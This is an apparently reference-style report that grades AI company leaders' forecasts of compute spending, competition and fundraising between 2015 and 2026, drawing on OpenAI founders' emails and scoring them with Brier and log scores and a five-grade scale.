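# The accuracy of AI leaders' forecasts about compute and competition, 2015 to 2026

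## The companies, the race argument and how a forecast is scored

Since at least 2015, founders and executives of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have forecast how much money and computing power the most capable systems would need, how fast competitors would improve and how many companies would survive. They also acted on these forecasts. OpenAI's founders, for example, gave up a purely non-profit structure because they expected to need billions of dollars for computers. A strategic forecast is a statement about future capital needs, rivals' progress or market structure that a leader makes or uses when deciding what the organisation should do.

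Predictions of when AI will match human beings attract more attention, but they are much harder to score. By one common definition, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, points out that nobody can check a forecaster's record on a one-time event that has not occurred. Forecasts of spending, chips and market share can be checked once their dates pass. The review rates trends in computing power and capital investment among the stronger signals about AI's future, and specific arrival dates among the weakest. It adds that someone who does well on short, well-specified questions may do badly on long, vague ones. An executive's correct forecast of the price of a data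 centre is therefore not enough reason to trust their date for AGI.

### The companies and their leaders

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders included Sam Altman, now its chief executive; Elon Musk, who also runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX; Greg Brockman, an engineer; and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher from Google. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018. The others set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, and Microsoft, led by Satya Nadella, soon became its main backer and supplier of computing.

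Among competitors, OpenAI's founders worried most about DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. In 2023, Google merged it with another in-house group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, ran the combined unit until August 2026. He then became chairman of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

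Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, with Dario Amodei as chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta, the owner of Facebook, builds its own models. Musk started xAI in March 2023. It merged with SpaceX early in 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI that July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). Statements from before the change carry the older name. These companies have the most computing power for frontier models, meaning models among the most capable at a given date. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware and finances, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as the largest frontier developers.

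Some AI developers rent most of their computing power from a small number of owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, rented computing power to it and sold products that compete with OpenAI's. Nvidia, led by Jensen Huang, designs many of the chips that all these companies buy, and gains when customers expect to need more.

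The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023, publishes its models for anyone to download. The Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba and start-up Moonshot AI do the same with many of theirs. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, sold shares to the public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts, so outsiders know more about their costs than about those of most larger companies.

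### Why computing power became the main cost

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Training produces a model, and running it for users afterwards is called inference. People measure compute in arithmetic operations, chips, electrical power or money, and a forecast in one unit does not always convert precisely into another.

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that large clusters of machines were well worth having, but that ideas from top people mattered more. By June 2017 he put more emphasis on compute, and he explained why in emails that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal fight with Musk. He wrote that a big cluster had once let a laboratory run many experiments side by side but could not speed up a single large one. An academic group could therefore keep up with Google, whose only advantage was the number of experiments it could run. Then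 several groups worked out how to use hundreds of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in neural networks) on one experiment, which could then be a hundred times larger than a single machine could handle in comparable time. Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly, and he concluded that the smallest competitive cluster had grown tenfold to a hundredfold.

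A month later he added that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of longer experiments. He concluded that the amount of training their hardware could complete in ten days limited what they were likely to discover. OpenAI had 600 GPUs at the time, and he wanted 5,000.

Researchers later measured how a model's performance depends on the compute and data used to train it. The regularities they found are known as scaling laws. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that these laws now have over a decade of evidence behind them. Because he sells AI models, his word alone should not settle how far the laws will hold.

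Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* breaks down Anthropic's 2025 spending using reports in the technology publication The Information. Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion and expenses of $9.7 billion. It spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and research. Epoch estimated the cost of inference at $2.7 billion from a reported gross margin of 40%, which implies that serving customers took 60% of revenue. Staff and everything else accounted for the remaining $2.9 billion, so compute made up 70% of expenses. The same calculation on the two Chinese companies' published figures gives 57% for MiniMax over the first nine months of 2025 and 62% for Z.ai over the first six. Epoch left out OpenAI because reports of its finances are less clear-cut, but thinks compute was its largest expense too.

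These sums go out of date quickly. Between July and September 2026 alone, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which puts the annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. In another 2026 analysis, Epoch AI converted OpenAI's disclosed electrical capacity into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia data-centre chip far faster than any of the 600 GPUs of 2017. The same analysis puts industry-wide capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year.

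When a leader predicts "the cost of training a model", the phrase can mean the cost of the final run that produces the released model or of all the research compute behind it. Epoch AI found that final runs were a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. A forecast of one sum is therefore a poor guide to the other, and a low figure for a final run does not show that a newcomer could have built an equivalent model for that money.

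### The race argument in five premises

According to the race argument, one should build a dangerous technology fast because a less careful rival will otherwise build it first. Altman made a version of this argument to Musk in an email in May 2015, before OpenAI existed. Anthropic makes it publicly in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The document describes the decision to develop a technology Anthropic considers potentially very dangerous as "a calculated bet". It argues that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", developers focused on safety should be at the frontier and not cede it to others.

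Governments also make the race argument, but about countries instead of companies. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It also quotes Zuckerberg, who in August 2026 supported actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

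Five premises carry the argument in both forms:

1. Someone will build the technology whether or not we do.
2. A rival is close.
3. More capital decides who wins.
4. The first to arrive keeps the lead.
5. We would be more careful than the rival.

The first four are forecasts or contain one. The claim that someone will build the technology anyway is a prediction about what would happen if the speaker held back. If it is wrong, restraint might prevent the danger altogether. This prediction is the hardest of the four to test because the leading developers have all gone ahead.

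A leader who claims that a rival is close is estimating how far behind the rival is now and forecasting how fast it will move. The leader is also assuming that the rival has the same goal. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Critics quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) go further, saying that the story of a US-Chinese race for global dominance began as a fiction and that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies. A leader may therefore judge Google correctly and China badly, or the reverse.

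The premise about capital combines two easily confused claims, one about how much money will be needed and the other that whoever spends the most will come out ahead. An executive who forecast the cost correctly could still be wrong that the biggest spender would win, if a competitor that spent less caught up or a rich one wasted its money.

How much a country loses by coming second depends on how long the leader stays ahead. Amodei has written that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could resemble Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider the extreme case of a lead large enough for complete world domination, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. They argue that without such an advantage, a race has no finishing line, much as there is no race for national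 income, and those who come second may eventually catch up.

The last premise, unlike the others, compares the speaker's character and methods with a rival's. It includes a prediction about how each would behave under pressure, but leaders who make the claim seldom attach a date or a measurable result. Judging it requires evidence about conduct, which a record of forecasts about chips and money cannot provide, whether those forecasts were good or bad.

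Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum build the national version of the race argument from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; sole control of it gives a decisive advantage; a nation's security depends on who has that control; and some other actor is racing or will race. They argue that even if all four held, racing would be a mistake, including for the likely winner, because haste raises the risks of war and of losing control of the technology. Money is not among their assumptions, but it is central for company leaders, who have left more figures to check on it than on any other subject. Formal models of the race usually take such beliefs as inputs, so the accuracy of the forecasts has to be assessed separately.

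### Accuracy, calibration and two scores

A forecast is more accurate the closer it is to the outcome. A forecaster is well calibrated when their stated confidence matches their results, so about nine in ten of the claims they make at 90% confidence should come true. If an executive makes ten predictions at 90% confidence each and six come true, she was right more often than not but badly overconfident. If she had said 60% each time, she would have been perfectly calibrated without knowing any better which six would come true.

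The Brier score for a forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If an executive gives a 90% probability to an event that does not happen, her Brier score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. She gave a 10% probability to the event not happening, so her log score is −ln(0.1) = 2.30. Lower is better on both scores.

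| Stated probability | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Event happens | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 90% | Event fails | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 50% | Either | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 1% | Event happens | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0% | Event happens | 1 | Infinite |

The executive gave each of her ten predictions a 90% chance of coming true, and six did. Her average Brier score is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by saying 50% every time. She would have averaged 0.24 if she had said 60% each time.

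Forecasters cannot improve their expected score under either rule by stating a probability they do not believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *b* and states *p*. The expected Brier score is *b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*². Its slope with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *b*), so it is lowest when *p* equals *b*. Stating *b* also gives the best expected log score. A chief executive who is raising money has other incentives, which these scores do not remove.

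The log score penalizes misplaced certainty far more than the Brier score does. In December 2018 Musk told OpenAI's leaders that its chance of being relevant beside Google, without a dramatic change, was "0%. Not 1%." If an event given a 0% chance happens, the Brier score is only 0.02 worse than it would have been for a forecast of 1%. The log score is infinite instead of 4.61, and no later run of good forecasts can make an infinite average finite. The log score suits someone who treats 0% as a literal claim of impossibility, while the Brier score is more forgiving of someone who uses it for emphasis.

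### Size error and the five grades

Many strategic forecasts are amounts, such as dollars, chips or gigawatts. The useful measure for these is the size error, which is the actual or latest figure divided by the forecast figure. If a leader predicts spending of $10 billion and the total is $40 billion, the size error is 4, and if the leader predicts $40 billion and the total is $10 billion, it is 0.25. Both forecasts are wrong by a factor of four, but the first is too low and the second too high. The division only makes sense if both figures measure the same thing, such as the final training run or capacity in use.

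Companies also revise their forecasts. When several successive forecasts cover the same quantity, the date of each one is called its vintage. Each vintage gets its own size error, because an accurate forecast made a month before the deadline does not make up for a poor one made three years earlier.

Each forecast receives one of five grades, on the facts as they stood in December 2026.

| Grade | When it applies |
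|---|---|
| Borne out | The event happened by the deadline, or the size error lies between 0.8 and 1.25 |
| Right in direction but wrong in size or date | Events moved the way the speaker said, but by a clearly different amount or too late |
| Wrong | The opposite happened, or the deadline passed without the change |
| Not yet due | The deadline lies after December 2026 and events have not already settled the matter |
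| Cannot be scored | The claim is too vague, its condition never held, or the facts are not public |

The band from 0.8 to 1.25 is a convention, and a narrower band would lower the ratings of a few forecasts. A forecast that gives a floor or a ceiling ("at least", "less than") is correct if the outcome falls on the right side of that limit. A claim with no date is scored only if events have clearly settled it.

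### Rules for difficult cases

Most leaders forecast in words rather than probabilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum collect three typical statements about AGI or something close to it. Amodei wrote that it could arrive "as early as 2026", Hassabis called it "probably three to five years away", and Altman was "confident" that OpenAI knew how to build it. Amodei's wording is compatible with arrival in 2026, in 2040 or never. Hassabis's "probably" means a probability above 50%, but one listener could reasonably take it as 55% and another as 85%.

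Verbal forecasts are graded on their literal meaning and never converted into percentages. Only forecasts that gave a numerical probability get a Brier or log score. Claims that something "may" or "could" happen are too weak to score. "Probably" and "likely" count as predictions that the thing will happen. Forecasts that use a flat "will", "certain" or "no chance" are graded the same way, but they also count as confident claims, and nearly all of a large group of confident claims should come true. Even a forecast with a number can be impossible to score. In February 2016 Musk wrote that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" might not pass 50% within two to three years but would likely pass 10%. No outcome could settle this, because he was forecasting the future probability of an event he did not define.

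Conditional forecasts say what will happen if something else does or does not change. Sarma and colleagues want more of them, because a bare 20% chance of some event gives a decision-maker little help in judging whether a given action would change that chance. But conditions also make it easier for forecasters to avoid being proved wrong. Musk's 0% applied only "without a dramatic change in execution and resources", so a big enough change would leave him neither right nor wrong. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that powerful AI is likely to follow if the scaling laws continue for a year or two more, so his forecast can't be tested if they don't. The rule is to settle first whether the condition held. If it did, the forecast is graded like any other, and if it did not, the forecast cannot be scored. Where the condition is as loose as "dramatic", the grade depends on how the scorer interprets that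 word, and the scorer has to state that interpretation.

A forecast can also change its own outcome. The semiconductor industry used Gordon Moore's observation about the steady growth in the number of components on a chip as a timetable, and Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted by Sarma and colleagues). A warning can instead prevent what it predicts. If a leader tells the board that a rival will overtake the company unless it spends more, the company may spend more and stay ahead. Claims that a competitor is racing are especially likely to affect the outcome, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that one country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race. This report grades the outcome whatever caused it, and notes how much power the speaker had over it. Correctly predicting a competitor's spending takes foresight, so it deserves more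 credit than a company's correct prediction of its own spending, which mostly reflects keeping to a plan.

AI leaders make some statements to raise money, attract staff or discourage rivals. When Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI in 2015, Musk urged them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others did not provide. By OpenAI's account, the non-profit eventually received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. If read as a forecast of donations, the announcement was too high by a factor of about seven. The critics in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* similarly say that talk of a race with China comes largely from people who stand to gain through investment or lighter regulation.

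A speaker's motive is a reason to doubt a forecast, but a fundraiser's forecast can still come true. The rule is therefore to grade the words as spoken, without a discount for self-interest, and to record the setting and what the speaker stood to gain. A pledge or target counts as a forecast only if the speaker also said it would be met. If the same person said something different in private at about the same time, both statements are recorded. Private documents also need some caution because they may be published selectively. In 2024, OpenAI chose which of its founders' emails to publish and blacked out parts of them while Musk was suing it.

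## Emails between OpenAI's founders, 2015 to 2018

Musk put his own selection of emails into the court record. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a money-making business, and by the time of the trial he was seeking up to $134 billion in damages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Both sides therefore had reason to publish whatever helped them. OpenAI wanted to show that Musk had agreed it needed vast sums, and Musk that his co-founders had promised him a non-profit. Fortune (2024) described the emails OpenAI released in March 2024 as showing that he had endorsed its fundraising. In *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, compiled for readers of the web forum LessWrong, the messages about the non-profit promise come mostly from court documents, while Sutskever's long email about hardware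 comes from OpenAI's blog.

Forecasts of enormous costs, unlike modest ones, suited OpenAI's defence. The founders also kept some of their thinking out of writing. In December 2018 Altman offered to discuss fundraising and hardware with Musk but said he would rather not put either in an email. The share of correct forecasts in the published messages is therefore likely to differ from the share in the full set. PBS reported that in May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims.

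### Google as the rival, 2015 and 2016

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he argued, someone other than Google should do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the field's top 50 or so people and hand the technology to the world through a non-profit.

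Nobody can score Altman's prediction that AI could not be stopped, because the leading laboratories have all gone ahead, and he later co-founded OpenAI, which made that outcome more likely. He also didn't address how long AI could be delayed. Even if AI was unstoppable in the long run, it might have arrived ten years later without OpenAI, and a delay that long would matter to anyone worried about the danger.

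The founders' first numerical forecast was the $1 billion pledge. In November 2015 Musk offered to cover whatever others did not give and told Brockman "This is real", which makes the pledge a forecast as well as publicity. The non-profit's tax returns, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, list contributions of $13.8 million in 2016, $33.2 million in 2017, $49.9 million in 2018, $33.6 million in 2019, $2.7 million in 2020 and almost nothing in 2021. These total $133.2 million, about 13% of the pledge, for a size error of 0.13.

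Accounts differ on how much Musk himself gave. He testified that he gave roughly $38 million in quarterly donations and office rent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In his legal complaint he had put the figure at about $44 million, The Decoder reported, and OpenAI's own figure is just under $45 million. On any of these figures he fell far short of his pledge, covering no more than about a twentieth of the gap that other donors left. The pledge did not depend on his co-founders staying, though he could argue that he stopped funding OpenAI in September 2017 because he thought they were about to leave and start a company. The pledge also had little to do with the budget even at the start. In February 2016, two months after the launch, Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, according to Tech Emails, a site that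 publishes documents from the trial.

The founders watched DeepMind closely and raised pay because of what they expected it to do. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone on the team, and he proposed raising pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year each. By Brockman's later account, OpenAI gave its founding staff an extra $100,000 each the next day. Musk was cheerful at that point, telling the team "I like the odds" even though he said rivals outgunned them by a ridiculous margin.

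In an email of 19 February 2016, Musk followed his unscorable forecast about DeepMind "creating a deep mind" with the rule that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Applying this rule to stated probabilities makes them deliberately miscalibrated and worsens their expected Brier score. The rule makes more sense as a guide to action for someone who loses more from a surprise than from preparing for a threat that never comes. Its value then depends on what people do in response to the exaggerated threat. Three days later, it led Musk to tell Brockman to make higher job offers, because otherwise OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind".

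Sutskever was calmer, telling Musk that OpenAI could achieve a "conventionally significant" result within six to nine months because its people were very good, and that a field-altering one would take longer. The first forecast is too vague to grade, but when Brockman listed the field's main achievements in January 2018, the only one he credited to OpenAI's own work was a video-game victory from August 2017, about nine months after Sutskever's forecast period ended.

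### Sutskever's forecasts of 2017

That victory was in Dota 2, a game usually played by two teams of five. On 12 June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI would solve the one-against-one version in a month. On 20 July he said OpenAI's program was on track to beat all humans within another month. The program beat the world's best players on 11 August, a month later than he first forecast but within his revised forecast.

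His forecasts about robots were less accurate. In the June update he promised that within six months a robot hand would solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or rotate a pair of Chinese exercise balls. In July he said the physical robot would solve the cube in September. In December 2018 Altman was still listing all three tricks as demonstrations for early 2019. OpenAI showed a hand solving the cube in October 2019, but it failed on most of the hardest scrambles. Sutskever also wrote in July 2017 that by the end of August OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misread them. Researchers have still not solved the problem.

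These promises were all about OpenAI's own experiments, which its staff understood better than anything else they forecast. The dates still slipped, which is a reason for caution about the more ambitious email Sutskever sent to Musk and Brockman on 12 July with the subject line "The business of building AGI".

In it he estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's laboratory 15,000 to 20,000, compared with OpenAI's 600. He thought OpenAI might still overtake them because there was "good reason to believe" that deep learning hardware would speed up tenfold each year for the next four to five years. New chips would take advantage of the fact that many of a neural network's calculations can be done at once.

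A tenfold gain every year compounds to a factor of 10,000 in four years and 100,000 in five. Nvidia's leading data-centre chip in mid-2017, the V100, could do about 125 trillion operations a second at the reduced precision common in training. The H100, which reached customers in late 2022, could do about 990 trillion at the same precision, an eightfold gain in five years, or roughly 50% a year. Counting the H100's even lower-precision modes puts the gain in the tens. Chips did get much faster, as forecast, but the gain was thousands of times smaller than predicted.

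Nvidia's V100 chip, announced two months earlier, may have misled Sutskever. It was about six times faster at this kind of arithmetic than the chip it replaced because Nvidia had added circuits designed for neural networks. A chip designer can make that change only once, but Sutskever was in effect assuming that similar gains would continue for several years.

This mistake bears on his best-known estimate. He wrote that OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially each year, but that there was reason to believe "AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". If chips had become 10,000 times faster, $10 billion would have bought far more compute than it did. Instead, developers ran larger experiments mainly by paying for more chips.

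Taken literally, Sutskever's $10 billion claim cannot be scored because it has no deadline. "Can ultimately" leaves room for someone to build AGI within that budget decades from now. As a guide to OpenAI's own spending, the figure was much too low. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development in 2025 alone, according to Quartz (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026) reported Brockman's May 2026 testimony that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year. The comparison is rough because these are annual bills that include rent and, in the second case, the cost of serving users. But on any reasonable accounting, OpenAI had spent more than $10 billion, and there was no agreement that it had built AGI.

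Sutskever also made four predictions for the three years ending in July 2020. He wrote that they "should" happen, which is closer to "probably" than to "certainly".

- Robotics would be "completely solved". It was not, and in December 2026 robots still cannot do most manual jobs reliably.
- AI would prove a long-standing unproven theorem. It had not done so by 2020, but AI systems were proving long-open conjectures by 2026.
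- AI would consistently win programming competitions. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the main university contest, one more than the best human team, so this came true about five years late.
- There would be convincing chatbots, though none that could pass the Turing test by making a judge mistake it for a person. A few research systems could hold a passable conversation by early 2020. ChatGPT, which meets any ordinary idea of "convincing", appeared in November 2022, more than two years late.

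Three of the four forecasts came true late, so Sutskever would have seemed a poor forecaster in 2020 but might seem an excellent one in 2026. Both judgements have some merit, but an organisation that has to pay for hardware needs forecasts that get the timing right as well as the direction.

Sutskever's forecast for AGI itself was vaguer. He wrote that in "as little as four years" each overnight experiment could use so much compute that, given the right algorithm, there would be a real chance of waking up to AGI. He predicted that researchers would find the algorithm within two to four more years of working with that much compute. That puts AGI in mid-2023 at the earliest. The forecast has no latest date, because he never said how much compute was enough, so nobody can tell when the two to four years began.

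Sutskever's request was small. He estimated that reaching 5,000 GPUs would cost no more than $12 million in equipment and $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. That works out at about $2,700 for each extra GPU, closer to the price of gaming cards in cheap servers than of Nvidia's data-centre chips. If he was relying on gaming cards, the plan soon ran into trouble. In March 2018 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, passed on news that Nvidia had changed its terms of service to push companies towards the more expensive models.

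OpenAI has not published how many GPUs it bought or what it paid, so nobody can check the $12 million figure. According to its tax returns, the non-profit spent $14.0 million on everything other than pay in 2017 and $38.4 million in 2018. Compute was probably the largest of these expenses, and if so, its cost passed Sutskever's combined ceiling of $18 million fairly quickly.

On 28 August 2017 Zilis reported to Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise much more than $100 million at the outset, because the data centre they needed would cost that much by itself. She suggested an initial round of $200 million to $1 billion. In 47 days the founders had gone from a $12 million purchase to a $100 million data centre. The two figures are for different projects, but such a quick change shows that the founders' idea of the cost was still unsettled.

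### Donors or investors

OpenAI (2024) wrote that all the founders had understood in 2017 that they would need "billions of dollars per year". None of the emails it has published from that year contains such a figure. Sutskever's $10 billion was a total, and Zilis's range was for a single round of funding. In the published emails, Musk was the first to ask for billions a year, in December 2018. OpenAI may have had unreleased conversations or documents in mind, but its recollection also supported its case in court.

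The founders agreed in 2017 that they needed more money, partly because of rivals. In July, Musk forwarded an article on China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and, at an unspecified date, a government project. Negotiations over the for-profit company collapsed in September, when Brockman and Sutskever told Musk they feared he would end up with absolute control of AGI.

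With the for-profit plan on hold, the founders had to estimate how much they could raise from donors. On 22 September, Zilis wrote that Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions and was unsure about more.

Altman was right. Donors gave $86 million from 2018 to 2021, including $20 million pledged in 2017 that arrived a year late, according to OpenAI's *Schedule O*, an attachment to one of its tax returns. Brockman and Sutskever's estimate cannot be scored, because it depended on an effort that OpenAI arguably never made, since within months it was designing a way to take investors' money instead. However, in a draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk in March 2019, OpenAI conceded that it had not managed to raise the money it needed as a non-profit.

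### January 2018

On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who was then running AI at Tesla, sent Musk a chart of how many papers each institution had submitted to a leading conference. Google had 83, and the next four, all universities, had 20 to 30 each. Karpathy called it an imperfect measure. Less than an hour later Musk forwarded the chart to OpenAI's leaders and told them OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He wrote that everyone except Google would become irrelevant without "immediate and dramatic action".

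A count of conference papers was weak evidence that OpenAI was certain to fail, and Brockman replied that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers. Musk's prediction also applied only if there was no "immediate" and dramatic action. He said he could think of only two remedies: a major expansion of OpenAI, with far more donated money and a stronger board, or a major expansion of Tesla's AI work. OpenAI did expand, but about a year later rather than immediately, and with investors' money instead of donations. Nobody can know whether it would have failed without that expansion.

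Karpathy wrote again just before midnight with a more careful argument. He put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at about $250 million, excluding compute, and guessed that they had since doubled. Alphabet could easily afford that with a profit of around $20 billion. He wrote that OpenAI was burning cash and that its funding model could not reach the scale needed to compete. If it published its research anyway, Google could copy any advance and apply it with more compute. He thought becoming a for-profit company would probably attract a lot of investment, but building a product from scratch would take a long time and distract the researchers.

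Karpathy proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla as its "cash cow". Under his plan, Tesla would have a working self-driving system in two to three years and pay for AI research by selling a lot of vehicles. He saw nothing else that could reach "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade". Musk forwarded the proposal to Brockman and Sutskever, saying Karpathy was "exactly right". He added that even Tesla had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google, but that the chance was not zero. Musk and Karpathy both worked for Tesla, and Musk would have controlled the combined company under their plan.

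Karpathy was right that OpenAI could attract investors. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft put in $1 billion in 2019, invested again in 2021 and added $10 billion in January 2023. His forecast about Tesla was wrong, as its cars still needed an attentive driver when his three years ended in January 2021. OpenAI found the capital elsewhere, and it expects to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, two and a half times the Alphabet profit that Karpathy cited as out of reach.

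Karpathy's forecast was wrong. He wrote that nothing except Tesla had even the potential to reach that scale, and OpenAI has shown that it had the potential. The grade depends a little on the word "sustainable". OpenAI lost $5.09 billion in 2024, according to Quartz, and Karpathy's decade runs to January 2028, so a generous scorer could call the forecast not yet due.

Brockman answered Musk the same evening with a plan to stay independent. He said possible backers had shown some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". He wrote that OpenAI had to build custom chips, a massive data centre and the best software team over three years. It hoped to grow from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 100 at the end of 2018, 300 at the end of 2019 and 900 at the end of 2020.

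His reading of investors was correct, and it was the most useful forecast in these emails because it identified the source of money that OpenAI went on to use. The staff numbers were targets that he never said OpenAI would meet, so they get no grade. OpenAI had about 100 employees in March 2019, which fits his first target and comes close to the 120 that Sutskever had wanted by that January. It then fell far behind his target of 900. Its staff costs in 2022, two years after the target date, were $89.31 million, which would have been less than $100,000 each for 900 people. OpenAI had offered new researchers $175,000 plus a bonus in 2016, so it must still have had far fewer than 900 people in 2022.

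Brockman's forecast about safety was wrong. He believed OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. In 2026 researchers are still looking for reliable ways to align and monitor models.

He also wrote that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". The charter that Altman sent to Musk in April 2018 turned this into a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The promise would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. To keep it, OpenAI's leaders would need to forecast a rival's progress accurately, and the founders had a poor record with much simpler forecasts.

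### The money OpenAI needed, and when

On 26 December 2018, ten months after leaving the board, Musk wrote to Sutskever and Brockman again. He said that "without a dramatic change in execution and resources", the probability of OpenAI being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was 0%, "Not 1%". Even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, he wrote: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He also feared that one man held humanity's future in his hands. The man's name is redacted in the version OpenAI published, but the copy on Tech Emails gives it as "Demis", meaning Hassabis.

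Altman had sounded much more relaxed nine days earlier, when he told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years even with aggressive growth. The non-profit ended 2018 with total assets of $25.9 million, about half of what it spent that year, and it owed $23.8 million. Altman may have been counting money that investors had promised to the for-profit arm. Nobody can test his estimate, because Microsoft's first billion dollars arrived within the two years.

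OpenAI's finances are well documented only up to 2018. From 2019 its tax returns cover just the non-profit, while most of the staff and spending moved to the for-profit arm.

| Year | Money in | Money spent |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million in donations | $11.2 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million in donations | $28.7 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million in donations | $51.5 million |
| 2019 | $1 billion from Microsoft, a first round from other investors, $33.6 million in donations | No public total |
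| 2020 | $2.7 million in donations | No public total |
| 2021 | A second Microsoft investment | Loss of about $270 million |
| 2022 | About $35 million in revenue | $544.5 million |

The later figures come from press reports. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI weighs raising more funding after losses doubled in 2022* (2023) gives a loss of $540 million for 2022, double the year before, which implies the figure for 2021. Fortune (2023) reported the revenue. Futurism, quoting Fortune, broke down the 2022 expenses into $416.45 million for computing and data, $89.31 million for staff and $38.75 million for everything else. As for Microsoft's second investment, GeekWire reports that Microsoft invested more than $12 billion after its first $1 billion. Subtracting the $10 billion of January 2023 leaves a little over $2 billion, most of which probably arrived in 2021.

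Brockman testified that OpenAI's computing cost roughly $30 million in 2017, more than the non-profit reported spending on everything that year. He may have been valuing discounted compute at its full price. In September 2016, Microsoft had offered OpenAI $60 million of cloud computing for $10 million. Musk said the offer made him feel nauseous because OpenAI would have had to promote Microsoft's products in return.

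Musk was right about the amount. OpenAI's 2021 loss and 2022 expenses totaled more than $800 million, and by 2024 its annual costs had reached $12.48 billion. If "billions" means at least $2 billion a year, the 2024 costs were more than six times that. Altman expected something similar, writing in a draft of the March 2019 announcement that OpenAI would have to raise "many billions of dollars in upcoming years".

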